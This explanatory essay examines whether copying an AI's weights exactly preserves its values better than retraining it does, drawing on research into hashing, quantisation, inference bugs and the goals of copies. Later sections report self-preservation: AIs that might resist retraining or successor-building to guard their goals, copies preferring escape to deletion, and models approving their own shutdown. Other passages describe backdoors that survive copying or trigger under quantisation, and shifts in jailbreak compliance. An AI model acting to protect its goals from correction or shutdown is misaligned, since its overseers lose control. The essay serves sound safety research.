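# Copying an AI's Weights Exactly versus Changing the AI While Keeping Its Values

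## Why copying weights is a different problem from changing them

A neural network is a program that uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from its target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights can stay unchanged for as long as anyone runs the network.

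Anyone who has the file containing an AI's weights can copy it exactly to another machine. They can also try to improve the AI by training it further, adding to the network or building a replacement. Someone who cares about the AI's values, such as its developer or conceivably the AI itself, might hope they survive either way. Copying the file preserves the values even if the person doing it knows nothing about them, but preserving them while improving the AI requires some knowledge of them, except under a condition that may or may not hold for real networks.

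### Weights, context and instances

A network's behavior depends on its weights and its context, which is all the input it receives while running, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and web search results. An instance is one running process that uses a given set of weights and has its own context. A company with a popular chatbot runs many instances at once, all with the same weights but each with a different conversation.

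Some AI agents also have persistent memory, which is text or data stored outside the weights and carried from one session to the next. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes such an agent, Ada, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The context of every session includes a written card with Ada's values, voice and ways of reasoning, along with notes that the software retrieves from earlier sessions, and neither the card nor the notes change the weights.

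Regulators need to distinguish an AI model from the system around it because they assign different duties to the makers of models and the makers of systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (its weights) and its architecture, while a system adds other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a prompt is not part of the model, while fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network, changes the model itself. Philosophers draw finer distinctions. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a list of six things an AI's "self" might mean: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the network together with the software around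 it. This section begins with the weights because copying duplicates them and training alters them.

Write *w* for the weights, *c* for the context and *a* for an action, which may be a scrap of text or a command to a tool. The network and the program that runs it then amount to a function,

P(*a* | *w*, *c*),

the probability that the system takes action *a* when its weights are *w* and its context is *c*. Longer stretches of behaviour follow from it. After the first scrap of text, *a*₁, the program adds *a*₁ to the context and applies the function again, so the probability of *a*₁ followed by *a*₂ is P(*a*₁ | *w*, *c*) × P(*a*₂ | *w*, *c* + *a*₁), and so on to the end of the conversation.

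Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) use nearly the same device in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They define an agent as a policy, a function from the whole history of its actions and perceptions to its next action. They note that standard learning algorithms follow a single policy in this sense, even though the response to a given state changes with learning, because the history keeps growing. Similarly, a chatbot that picks up the rules of a new card game halfway through a conversation changes its behavior without any change to *w*.

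### Values as dispositions

A disposition is what a system would do, or how likely it is to do it, in a given situation, including situations it has never encountered. The function P specifies the system's dispositions in every context. Values are the dispositions that determine which outcomes a system favours, as distinct from its skill at achieving them. The word "values" here implies nothing about consciousness.

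People who test AI systems similarly distinguish capabilities from propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) counts emergent goals and values among the propensities. There is some evidence that the two can vary separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduces benchmarks for four propensities: preferring red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge). Between systems with similar capability profiles, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. This is encouraging, though a preference for red is very different from the values people worry about in an AI. The finding also means that an ordinary task score reflects both capability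 and propensity.

An exact copy of an AI's weights also preserves tendencies that show up only in situations the AI has never met. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib describes an experiment with an AI that learned to open locked chests in a virtual environment. Each chest took one key, and the AI was rewarded only for opening chests. There were always more chests than keys during training, so picking up every key was useful. When the experimenters put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. The tendency to collect keys it didn't need was already in the weights during training, but nothing there revealed it. Anyone who copied the weights at that point would have copied the tendency too, without suspecting it.

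### The argument for the asymmetry

If the copy's weights *w*′ equal the original's weights *w*, and the same program runs both, then P(*a* | *w*′, *c*) = P(*a* | *w*, *c*) for every action *a* and every context *c*, including contexts nobody has thought to try. The two may still produce different actions on a given occasion, because the program draws at random from these probabilities.

Now let V be a rule that takes all of a system's dispositions and returns its values, leaving out mere skill. People may disagree about V, or have no idea how to state it. For an exact copy this makes no difference. The input to V is the same, so the output is the same, whichever rule V turns out to be. (Goals that mention their holder, such as "that I survive", need separate treatment, since the same words in two copies name two individuals.)

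Copying doesn't require the AI to understand itself either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that an agent can't contain a complete model of itself, because the model would have to be as big as the agent. A copy of the weights is as big as the network, but it doesn't have to fit inside the network, and nobody has to read it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long analysis of whether advanced AI could fix values in place for millions of years, contrasts stored minds with written records. The Bible has too little detail for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought of the moral dilemmas that later technology raised, whereas people could ask a stored mind.

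An upgrade, unlike a copy, is meant to make P(*a* | *w*′, *c*) differ from P(*a* | *w*, *c*) in at least some contexts, namely those where the old system did badly. There are exceptions. Everitt and colleagues mention modifications that save computing time and leave behaviour essentially identical, and Salib considers an AI that improves only its own hardware. Even then, he suspects, running orders of magnitude faster could produce new priorities. In the notation above, the function would stay the same, but the contexts it was applied to would become very different. Outside such cases, "nothing changed" is useless as a test, because good upgrades fail it along with bad ones. An upgrade should change P while keeping V the same, and checking this requires V, or at least a workable approximation to it.

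*rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses a chess-playing robot to illustrate how a system would respond to an attempt to alter its utility function, which is the score it gives to outcomes and tries to maximize. If someone changed the function so that checkers counted too, the robot would play less chess, so the change is a loss according to its current utility function. Someone could instead teach the robot checkers purely as a skill. After either change, it plays decent checkers on request. The difference shows only when the two games compete for its time, and someone has to decide beforehand to look for that difference.

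Observing an AI's behaviour can't replace that decision, because behaviour alone doesn't determine values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function R, which specifies its goals, and a planner *p*, which turns R into a policy π, so that *p*(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner can ignore R and always return π. So however much an upgrade changes an AI's behaviour, the change can be described as one in its planning alone, with its goals unchanged. Behaviour doesn't determine even the sign of the reward function. If −*p* is the planner that does with R what *p* does with −R, then the pair (−*p*, −R) yields the same policy as (*p*, R), so an agent doing its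 best to maximise R behaves exactly like one doing its best to minimise −R.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't separate the sensible descriptions from the silly ones, because some of the silly ones are among the simplest available. Separating them requires what the two call normative assumptions, which can't be learned from observation, however much we have. They were writing about human preferences, but the algebra holds for any policy.

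Even so, the judgement about what counts as a change of value needn't be arbitrary. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so they must already share many of these assumptions. The theorem also covers only behaviour, and evidence from inside a network might narrow the possibilities, although someone would still have to decide which internal structure counts as a goal. Somebody has to make these judgements when changing an AI while keeping its values, but not when copying its weights exactly.

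### Goals in a file of their own

All this assumes that the goals can't be separated from the rest of the weights. Suppose the weights came in two parts, *w* = (*g*, *s*), with the goals in *g* and all the knowledge and skill in *s*. An engineer could then store *g* as redundantly as they liked and replace *s* with something better. "Nothing changed" would work again as a test, applied to *g* alone, and nobody would need to understand what *g* meant. Having a separate values file would turn most of the problem of changing an AI back into the problem of copying one.

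*AGI and Lock-in* takes this possibility seriously and gives an explicit utility function as an example. It also observes that humans, the only general intelligence available for study, seem instead to have values distributed over many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. *Scheming AIs* (2023) illustrates what follows with a machine that adjusts your brain to make you better at stacking bricks. The machine stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. Even if you already want above all to stack bricks, the machine may not leave your motives alone. Your love of bricks and your talent for stacking them may both consist partly in where your attention goes and what your impulses are, in which case the machine can hardly adjust one without adjusting the other.

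Salib distinguishes two goals within a single AI. The first is its objective function, the formula used to calculate its reward during training. This is legible code that the AI could paste into a more capable successor. The second is what the AI learned to pursue under that formula, which may be something else. For example, an AI that earned its reward by bending wire into paper clips might end up valuing the bending. If it gave its successor the same formula, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and end up valuing casting. The formula would have been copied exactly, but the first AI's learned goal would be lost. Salib writes that learned goals are scattered across billions of parameters, though he limits this claim to current methods of machine learning and does not extend it to every possible AI.

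Even if an AI's values were stored in a separate file, keeping that file unchanged might not preserve them. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that most goals refer to things through the system's other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to the goals if those concepts shift. If *g* contains "make paper clips" and the concept of a paper clip is in *s*, then rebuilding *s* could change what the goal refers to even if *g* stays the same. Separability is therefore probably a matter of degree. How separable goals are in trained networks is an empirical question, but the argument depends only on the claim that the more cleanly the goals can be separated from the rest of the system, the less one has to know to keep them.

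### Storage errors and changes from correct processing

Two quite different things can alter stored values. One is that disks and chips occasionally flip a bit, and engineers have a good remedy for this, which is redundancy. They can store three copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy fails independently one time in a thousand, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Engineers can protect computation in the same way, by running each step on several pieces of hardware and taking the most common result. Copies in the same data centre don't fail independently if an earthquake destroys the whole building, but keeping copies in distant places deals with that.

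Error correction works because there is a right answer, the original bit, to restore. Section 6.2 of *AGI and Lock-in* notes that it guarantees only that data is stored correctly and programs are executed correctly. An AI working in the world has to learn new facts and revise its heuristics. If it does this by changing its weights, its values can change even when every bit is exactly what the training procedure called for. Error correction would then preserve the altered weights for as long as anyone wanted. *AGI and Lock-in* says that such drift might be exceptionally rare but that it is hard to be confident of this, so it proposes resets and supervision as safeguards.

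### Where the question came from

The worry is older than large language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008), Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems would come to protect their utility functions from modification. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that a subtle change to a system's goals could, from its current point of view, spoil its conduct for the whole of its future. He recognized that early systems might have goals buried somewhere in an algorithm, but he expected them to extract those goals and represent them explicitly. That amounts to predicting that AIs with entangled goals would write themselves a values file, though he did not explain in the ten-minute talk how a neural network would do this.

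*Embedded Agency* later treated building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals over time as much the same problem. Salib applied this to machine learning, arguing that an AI building a better AI has its own alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intends. He concluded that many AIs would have reason to hold off on building one. He accepted that exact copies would start with identical goals, but he expected such goals to refer to their holder by default ("the metal that I bend"), which would make a copy a competitor.

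The operations people perform on AI systems range from pure copying to outright replacement. Adding context or memory doesn't change the dispositions in the weights, but one needs to know which of them the new text will bring out.

| Operation | Do the weights change? | What one must know to keep the values |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | No | Nothing about the values, only that the two files match |
| Add context | No | How the new text affects what the instance does |
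| Add persistent memory | No | The same, and what earlier sessions have left in the memory |
| Fine-tune | Yes | Which changes in behaviour are changes of value, and how to detect them |
| Enlarge | Yes, and there are more of them | Nothing at first, if the larger network gives the same outputs as the smaller one; once training resumes, the same as for fine-tuning |
| Replace | Yes, all of them | What the values are, in enough detail to instil them in the successor, or a test that would reveal their absence |

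## What an exact copy preserves, and what can still go wrong

Copying an AI mostly means copying a file. A network with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about 27 minutes. One program reads the file from a disk, sends it in pieces, writes them to another disk and checks that the copy matches the original. Another program then loads the weights into the memory of the chips that will run the network.

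The check uses a hash, a short number that a fixed procedure computes from the whole file. SHA-256, a common procedure, yields 256 bits whether the file holds a sentence or a trillion weights, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits. The sender and the receiver each compute the hash. If their results match, the chance that accidental damage went undetected is about one in 10⁷⁷. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches a given file's SHA-256 hash, so the check also detects tampering, provided the receiver got the original's hash from someone trustworthy.

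A hash reveals damage but can't repair it. After a bad transfer, the sender can resend the damaged piece. Redundancy helps when the only stored file has decayed and there is no intact copy to resend. Suppose each stored bit is wrong with probability *p* = one in a million, which is far worse than a real disk. The trillion weights take 16 trillion bits.

| Storage | Chance that a given bit ends up wrong | Expected wrong bits in the whole file |
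|---|---|---|
| One copy | *p* | 16 million |
| Majority of three copies | about 3*p*² | 48 |
| Majority of five copies | about 10*p*³ | 0.00016 |

With five copies, the chance that any bit of the file is wrong is roughly one in 6,000. Most of the 48 errors left by three copies would be harmless. But in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, about three of them would flip the bit that most affects a weight's size, turning 0.01, for example, into about 3 × 10³⁶. The network would then probably produce gibberish, which would be easy to notice.

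Storing everything five times is wasteful, and section 4.2 of *AGI and Lock-in* points to error-correcting codes as a better method. A simple code adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit covers a different subset of the data, so the pattern of failed checks identifies which bit is wrong. The noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that for long enough files, a small constant proportion of extra storage can make the probability of error as low as we like. If one bit in a million is wrong, the theoretical minimum is about 0.002% extra storage, or 43 megabytes on top of the 2 terabytes. The theorem doesn't specify which code to use, but the best known codes come close to this limit. Protecting a computation requires more overhead. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a calculation of *w* steps needs a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w* to keep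 its error rate constant, which is manageable even when *w* is huge.

These methods need discrete numbers, because once an analogue device drifts slightly, there is no exact value to restore. Almost all AI systems today use discrete numbers.

### What has to travel with the weights

Matching hashes establish that two files are the same. For two systems to behave the same way, several other things have to match as well:

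- the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and without which the file is a long list of numbers;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (the scraps that the network reads and writes) and gives each one a number;
- the inference code, or engine, which carries out the arithmetic;
- the numerical precision of that arithmetic;
- the sampling settings, which govern how the program picks each token from the network's probabilities;
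- the standing instructions that the operator places at the start of every context.

The weights a program runs can differ from those in the file, even if nobody has changed the file. For example, a program may round 16-bit weights to 8 bits as it loads them. The file on disk still passes its hash check, but the network in memory is no longer an exact copy.

The argument for copying assumed that the same program runs both sets of weights. The function is really P(*a* | *w*, *c*, *r*), where *r* stands for the engine, the precision, the sampling settings and anything else that can vary in how the network is run. Copying the file keeps *w* the same, but *r* can still differ.

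### Why identical weights can give different outputs

The most familiar reason an exact copy can answer the same question differently is that the program picks each token at random, according to the network's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

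In practice it often doesn't, because computers round. They store most numbers in neural networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
```

In the first line, rounding discards the 0.1 because it is so small next to 10²⁰. This example comes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which found that the order of additions changes between runs mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the graphics chip splits up its sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but multiplying the same two matrices a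 thousand times on a graphics chip gave results identical to the last bit.

The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", while 8 gave it as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

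Queens is in New York City, so this split hardly matters. A split like this could matter more in a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. Changing the batch size, or the number or version of the graphics chips, was enough to cause this.

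### Noise around one disposition, or a shift

If *r* varies from request to request without biasing the answers in any particular direction, its effects should roughly cancel over many requests, and we can treat them as noise around one disposition. But if two operators each fix *r* differently, the answers to every request are biased in a consistent way, and the operators' users meet different dispositions even though the weights match.

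In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on several inference engines, with the same hardware and requested sampling settings, and scores differed by up to 16.6 percentage points. The largest gap was on school mathematics problems, where a small reasoning model scored 78.5% on the reference engine and 61.9% on another, Ollama. Ollama was adding an extra token at the start of the prompt and applying a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 12.

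After Pape and colleagues accounted for such defaults, numerical differences remained, but no single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores. For example, with one kind of caching switched off, the model answered seven more of 198 science questions correctly on one engine and one fewer on another.

The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, also differed by 8.9 points between engines. Ollama's defaults worsened this model's mathematics performance the most, so they may explain part of this safety difference too. All the models in the experiment had between 4 and 30 billion weights, and larger models may be less sensitive to the choice of engine.

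Faults in the serving software can also change what users get. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the reply to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle.

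The third bug's history began in 2024, when engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token, because parts of it working at different precisions identified different tokens as the most probable. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

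Errors like these don't cancel out, because they make answers worse, not just different. They were also hard to detect. Anthropic writes that its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Verifying every copy of the weights would not have helped find the cause.

Outsiders have an even harder time checking which model is running. Many people use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, through companies that run the models and return only text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, note that costs and the demand for speed give these companies a reason to substitute smaller or more coarsely rounded models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test of whether replies from the company and replies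 from a trusted copy of the weights could have come from the same distribution. They applied it to nine companies serving four Llama models.

Honest companies also fail tests for exact equality, because they choose different temperatures, penalties and system prompts (standing instructions). *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit designed to tolerate these choices. It measures how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model, adjusts for one temperature across the whole batch, and counts the replies that still look out of place. All 26 ordinary services tested, each offering one of two open models, passed, with false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits of any one service. But a service that added its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

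Passing this audit is limited evidence of identical behaviour. The method is designed to discount shifts that affect the whole batch, which might include a shift in values. In one setting, a quarter of the long replies came from the previous release of Qwen, running on the developer's own platform, and the audit detected this only 7% of the time. A developer's own service may also differ from the weights it publishes. The developer of one of the two models appears to apply a penalty for repeated tokens, and leaving such penalties out of the calibration caused false alarms in 27% of audits of its service.

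Ordinary skill tests show smaller differences. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared seven commercial routes to one model on a set of difficult science questions, and accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 74.7%, with overlapping margins of error. The evidence so far fits the view that rounding makes answers vary randomly, while settings, added instructions and bugs shift them in a consistent direction. Operators can correct these shifts once they know about them.

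### Rounding the weights themselves

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights, and takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original. People do this to run models on phones and laptops. It is perhaps the smallest routine change to a network, because it involves no new training and isn't intended to change behaviour. But *w*′ no longer equals *w*, so the guarantee that came with exact copying no longer applies.

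Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, list quantisation alongside hardware faults and random noise in the weights as changes that may be enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made a model more likely to refuse. The quantisation method seems to matter a lot. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some quantised copies, but by no more than 3 in any copy that used Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format.

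*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, which compared three small chat models with their quantised copies. Kaya gave the originals and the copies the same harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. The 8-bit copies, which served as a baseline, usually produced different text from the originals. For between 3% and 10% of the requests, one reply counted as harmful and the other did not. These changes went in both directions, and none of the three models became measurably more or less harmful overall.

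Two of the 4-bit copies did shift, in opposite directions. When the start of its reply was written for it, the Qwen2.5-3B copy produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original, as judged by another language model. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19 points, with a very wide margin of error. The Llama-3.2-3B copy, with nothing written for it, complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant shift in either test.

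Any disturbance of that size might have had the same effect, so Kaya made further copies with fake rounding errors as large as the real ones. Kaya shuffled the real errors among neighbouring weights in some copies and replaced them with random noise in others. These copies moved by as much as 7 points in either direction, but barely moved on average. Doubling the real error roughly doubled the shift, and reversing its sign appeared to reverse the shift, although the reversed copies didn't differ significantly from the originals on their own. The shift therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors.

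A quantised file carries the same rounding errors into every conversation on every machine that runs it, whereas batching varies from one request to the next. Rounding errors can therefore cause a lasting shift in any one copy's behaviour, even if they look like noise across all the copies someone might have made.

A rounded copy can keep nearly all its skill and still refuse different things, and the usual quality checks can miss the change. When Kaya applied only half of Llama's rounding error, the probabilities Llama gave to ordinary text hardly changed, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. The experiment covers only three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, so it can't establish how often larger models shift. One person also supplied all the human labels.

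It is harder to tell whether Llama's values changed. Perhaps it cares about the same things but has become warier of a certain style of writing. Someone has to judge whether its values changed, which would be unnecessary with an exact copy.

### Flaws that copying keeps

An exact copy keeps the original's flaws. If the original writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its context, the copy does too. Researchers call this a backdoor if someone planted it deliberately. Comparing hashes can't reveal a backdoor, because a match shows only that the two files are the same.

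Taking a majority vote among exact copies doesn't correct a flaw in the original either, because every copy has the same flaw and votes the same way. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, to cancel out random drift in their values. That could work for drift that happens after copying, but systems that start from the same flawed weights may well agree on the wrong answer.

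An exact copy also keeps the original's inconsistencies. Suppose an AI must choose between mercy and punishment in some dilemma, and favours whichever side's argument it reads first. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this kind of order dependence as one reason to suspect that new information has made a system's values drift, but a system could have it from the start. An exact copy would give the same conflicting verdicts, so consulting it wouldn't help determine which one the original "really" held.

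Some flaws appear only when the running conditions change. Pape and colleagues cite security research in which small numerical differences between computing platforms activate a backdoor. Kaya notes that attackers can also construct a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. A developer could test such a model thoroughly, find nothing wrong and publish the hash. Anyone who downloaded the file could confirm that it matched the one the developer tested, but the model would still behave badly if they rounded its weights to 4 bits.

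## When identical copies want different things

Suppose a developer makes an exact copy of an AI that makes paper clips, and gives the original and the copy ten units of metal to share, with each unit enough for one clip. If both AIs want as many paper clips as possible to exist, they are partners, and neither cares which of them makes the clips. But if each wants as many as possible *made by me*, they are rivals despite having identical weights, because any metal that one uses is lost to the other.

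Let each AI either share the metal or grab what it can. Grabbing wastes some of the metal, and more if both do it.

| A's choice | B's choice | Clips A makes | Clips B makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Share | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Grab | Share | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Share | Grab | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Grab | Grab | 3 | 3 | 6 |

An AI that wants clips to exist cares only about the total. Sharing raises the total from 9 to 10 if the other AI shares, and from 6 to 9 if the other grabs, so it is better off sharing either way. An AI that wants to make the clips itself cares only about its own count. Grabbing raises that count from 5 to 8 if the other shares, and from 1 to 3 if the other grabs, so it is better off grabbing either way. Two copies with the first goal therefore make ten clips in total, while two copies with the second make six, or three each instead of the five each they would have made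 by sharing. Game theorists call the second case a prisoner's dilemma.

An exact copy might reason that its twin will make the same choice it does. That leaves only the rows where both do the same thing, so it would share. Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. Even if it is, the copies would cooperate without wanting the same thing, because each would still prefer the row where it gets eight.

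This is consistent with the earlier argument that a rule for reading off values must give the same answer for an exact copy. The rule does give the same answer for both copies, but for the second goal that answer contains what philosophers call an indexical, a word like "I" or "here" whose reference depends on who uses it and where. If A makes *a* clips and B makes *b*, the first goal gives both of them the score *a* + *b*, while the second gives A the score *a* and B the score *b*. Similarly, two people who each think "I want the last seat" have the same thought and compete for the seat. If the goal instead used a proper name, as in "clips made by machine 4", both copies would work for machine 4, provided they agreed on which machine that was.

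Copying an AI's weights exactly preserves any goal that refers to whichever AI holds it, even if nobody knows the goal is there. But anyone who expects the copies to work together needs to know whether they have such goals.

### Does training produce self-referring goals?

Salib considers exact copying as an option for an AI that wants to do more but fears that retraining would change its goals. Such an AI could run millions of copies of itself in parallel. He has two doubts. The first is that large groups of agents, such as companies and governments, often act in ways that don't match their members' goals. The second, which he thinks is more important, is that the copies' goals will probably be self-referring.

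He argues that an AI's learned goals have to correlate with its reward formula, even when the two differ. The formula usually has to reward the AI only for what it does itself, because an AI rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn almost nothing. So the goals it learns will probably be about what it does itself.

An example with invented numbers shows why he is right about the reward. Suppose the world's output of paper clips varies by about a million from day to day, and a good decision by the AI adds ten. Averaging over *n* days divides the variation by √*n*, so it would take ten billion days to reduce the variation to the size of the AI's contribution.

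The step from the reward to the goal is weaker. How a trainer assigns reward determines which behaviour gets stronger, but not how the AI represents its goal. Salib relies on this gap in his example of the paper-clip AI that comes to value bending metal. If the learned goal can leave out "paper clips", it can also leave out "by me". In a training environment with no other clip-makers, "clips made by me" and "clips made" earn the same reward in every episode, so the reward can't favour one over the other. Salib's chest-opening AI kept collecting keys it didn't need, but this doesn't show whether it wanted to collect the keys itself or just wanted them collected.

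The requirement that goals correlate with reward doesn't settle the matter even when there are other clip-makers. If their output varies independently of the AI's, the correlation between the AI's own output and the total is

σₐ / √(σₐ² + σ_b²),

where σₐ and σ_b measure how much the AI's output and everyone else's vary. The correlation is 1 if the others' output never changes, and still about 0.71 if it varies as much as the AI's. What would separate the two goals is training in which the AI can make more clips by taking metal from someone else, or has to give up some of its own output to help. An AI trained against rivals would be more likely to end up with "mine", and one trained in a team with a joint score would be more likely to end up with "ours".

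Salib's argument has some merit. An AI acts only through its own outputs, so much of what it learns will be habits such as "bend the metal in front of you". Two copies with this habit would conflict whenever they reached for the same piece, even though the habit doesn't rank one copy's clips above the other's. They would behave like rivals because neither had learned to take the other into account. His argument is a good reason to expect conflict between copies of an AI that trained alone or against competitors, but it doesn't establish that self-referring goals are the default.

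### The older debate about copied human minds

Natural selection shaped people among competitors, and people have goals that refer to themselves. Section 5.2 of *AGI and Lock-in* gives this as a drawback of preserving human values with brain emulations, which are detailed software models of particular human brains. Copies of one person could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. The paper suggests that designing an AI from scratch should give its designers more control over its goal.

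Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour emulations that overcame this conflict. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times over, but self-concerned copies would rather escape than be deleted.

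Whether a copy would accept deletion depends partly on what it thinks survival is. Shulman cites a survey asking philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys someone's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But the question concerned a person's later self, which Shulman calls a copy-descendant. Two copies of the same original are copy-siblings, and someone could care a great deal about their copy-descendants without caring at all about their copy-siblings.

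Shulman's answer is that an AI that cares equally about its two future copies will want them to care about each other, because that is likely to serve its own preferences best. In the paper-clip example, an AI that counts its descendants' clips as its own would, before copying, want the two copies to share and make ten clips. After copying, each copy would want to grab rather than share. The AI would therefore have reason to change "clips made by me" to "clips made by any of us" in its copies. But then they would no longer be exact copies, and changing the goal without disturbing anything else requires knowing how the goal works. Shulman suggests experimenting on the education of many copies to find suitable methods.

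In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that copies need to share values at all. He argues that copies whose values match perfectly can still coordinate poorly, and that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains Shulman described at less cost. Emulations could even agree to the terms of their lives before being created, including that a copy's life ends when it can no longer pay for its computing. In the table's example, a court could impose a four-clip fine for grabbing metal. Grabbing would then yield 4 instead of 8 when the other copy shares, and −1 instead of 3 when the other grabs, so sharing would be better in both cases, even for a copy that cares only about its own clips.

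Hanson also suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that could be copied across a large system with little effort, and he doubted that values separate so easily from the rest of a mind. A reader commented below his post that if all the copies share the value that the individual comes first, sharing values gives them little advantage. I think that is the right way to read the disagreement for exact copies, which start out sharing all their values, including the selfish ones.

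### What current models take "me" to mean

Identical copies can want the same thing even when their goal refers to themselves. If an AI takes "me" to mean its weights, then "clips made by me" includes clips made by every instance running those weights. The copies want different things only if "me" means something narrower, such as the running process.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, told each of five open-weight models that another deployment had the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes.

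They then fine-tuned separate versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" as one of five things: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. The versions trained to identify with their weights now called the identical deployment "me" in 70% of answers, while those trained to identify with the running instance never did.

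The training also changed what the models chose. Hao and Ho proposed shutting down a model's deployment, deleting its parameters and giving its work to a substitute.

| Version | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47% | 58% |
| "I" means the weights | 74% | 18% |
| "I" means the running instance | 11% | 5% |

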